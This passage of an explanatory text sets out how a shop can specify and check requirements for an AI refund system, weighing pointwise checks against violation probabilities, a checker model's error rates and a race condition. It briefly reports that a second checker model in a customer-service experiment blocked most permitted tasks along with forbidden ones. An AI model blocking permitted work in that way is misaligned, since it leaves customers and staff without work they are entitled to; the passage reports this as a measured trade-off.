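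This is usually a good trade for the shop, because a referral takes a few minutes of a clerk's time, whereas an overpayment may be impossible to recover. The shop can therefore set a much looser limit on referrals, such as 3 percent. About 100 test requests without a referral would support that limit at 95 percent confidence. But the trade depends on having a safe alternative to acting. A car's automatic brake has no such alternative in an emergency, because not braking can be as dangerous as braking wrongly.

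The shop could use a second AI model as a checker for R2, but the checker would also make errors. Suppose it catches 80 percent of wrong refunds and blocks 5 percent of correct ones. In 10,000 requests with 200 wrong refunds, it blocks 160 of those and lets 40 through, so R2 still needs a violation probability, now for the component and the checker together. It also blocks 490 correct refunds, so about three quarters of the refunds it sends to staff are correct. Similarly, the second model in the customer-service experiment blocked nearly all forbidden tasks but also most of the permitted ones.

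Bensalem and colleagues, who argue for probabilistic contracts, prefer yes-or-no certification where it is achievable, but they think it is the wrong target for a whole AI system, partly because the randomness of language models makes it ill-defined. This overstates the problem, because the classical definition allows a component to behave in several ways, and the model with its checker satisfies R1 under that definition. Their other reason is more convincing. Noisy sensors and incomplete observations can make a guarantee derived from a formal model fail in use, just as R1 fails for the shop when an order record is wrong. They also note that even if a layer gives a definite yes or no on each input, a guarantee over a population of inputs is still probabilistic.

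### Sorting the requirements

The shop can use the following questions to decide which form each requirement should take:

1. Can code tell, before the action happens, whether it would break the requirement? If not, split off any part that code can test and set a violation probability for the rest.
2. Does the requirement forbid something, or does it say that something must eventually happen? If something must happen, add a deadline and let ordinary code act when it passes.
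3. Does every route to the action go through the check? If not, add checks or remove the capability.
4. Is there a safe alternative when the check fails? If not, the requirement needs a violation probability even if code can test it.

A requirement that passes all four can have a pointwise guarantee. The shop should list the data that the check relies on in the assumption and set a limit on refusals. For the refund system, the result could look like this:

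| Requirement | Form | How the shop meets it |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds the order total (R1) | Pointwise | The checker compares r with T |
| All refunds on one order together stay within the total | Pointwise | The checker adds earlier refunds from the order record |
| Refunds above 200 euros need staff approval | Pointwise | A temporal rule blocks the payment until approval |
| The confirmation email states the amount paid | Pointwise | Code fills in a template, with no AI component |
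| Orders past the policy's time limit go to staff (part of R2) | Pointwise | The checker compares dates |
| The refund is the amount the policy grants (rest of R2) | Violation probability of 0.02 | Clerks judge a random sample |
| The system settles requests without staff | At most 3 percent referred | The shop counts referrals |
| The order total is correct | Assumption | Staff audit a sample of records |

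The rule about earlier refunds can fail if two requests for the same order arrive together, because both checks may read the record before either payment appears in it. The checker should handle one request per order at a time and reserve the amount in the record before it releases the payment.

With the checker in place, the R1 line no longer needs ε, the input distribution or the model version. The shop should still log every amount the checker blocks. If blocked amounts rise from one to five per 10,000 requests, R1 still holds, but the model or the mix of requests has probably changed. The shop's clerks should then judge a new sample for R2.
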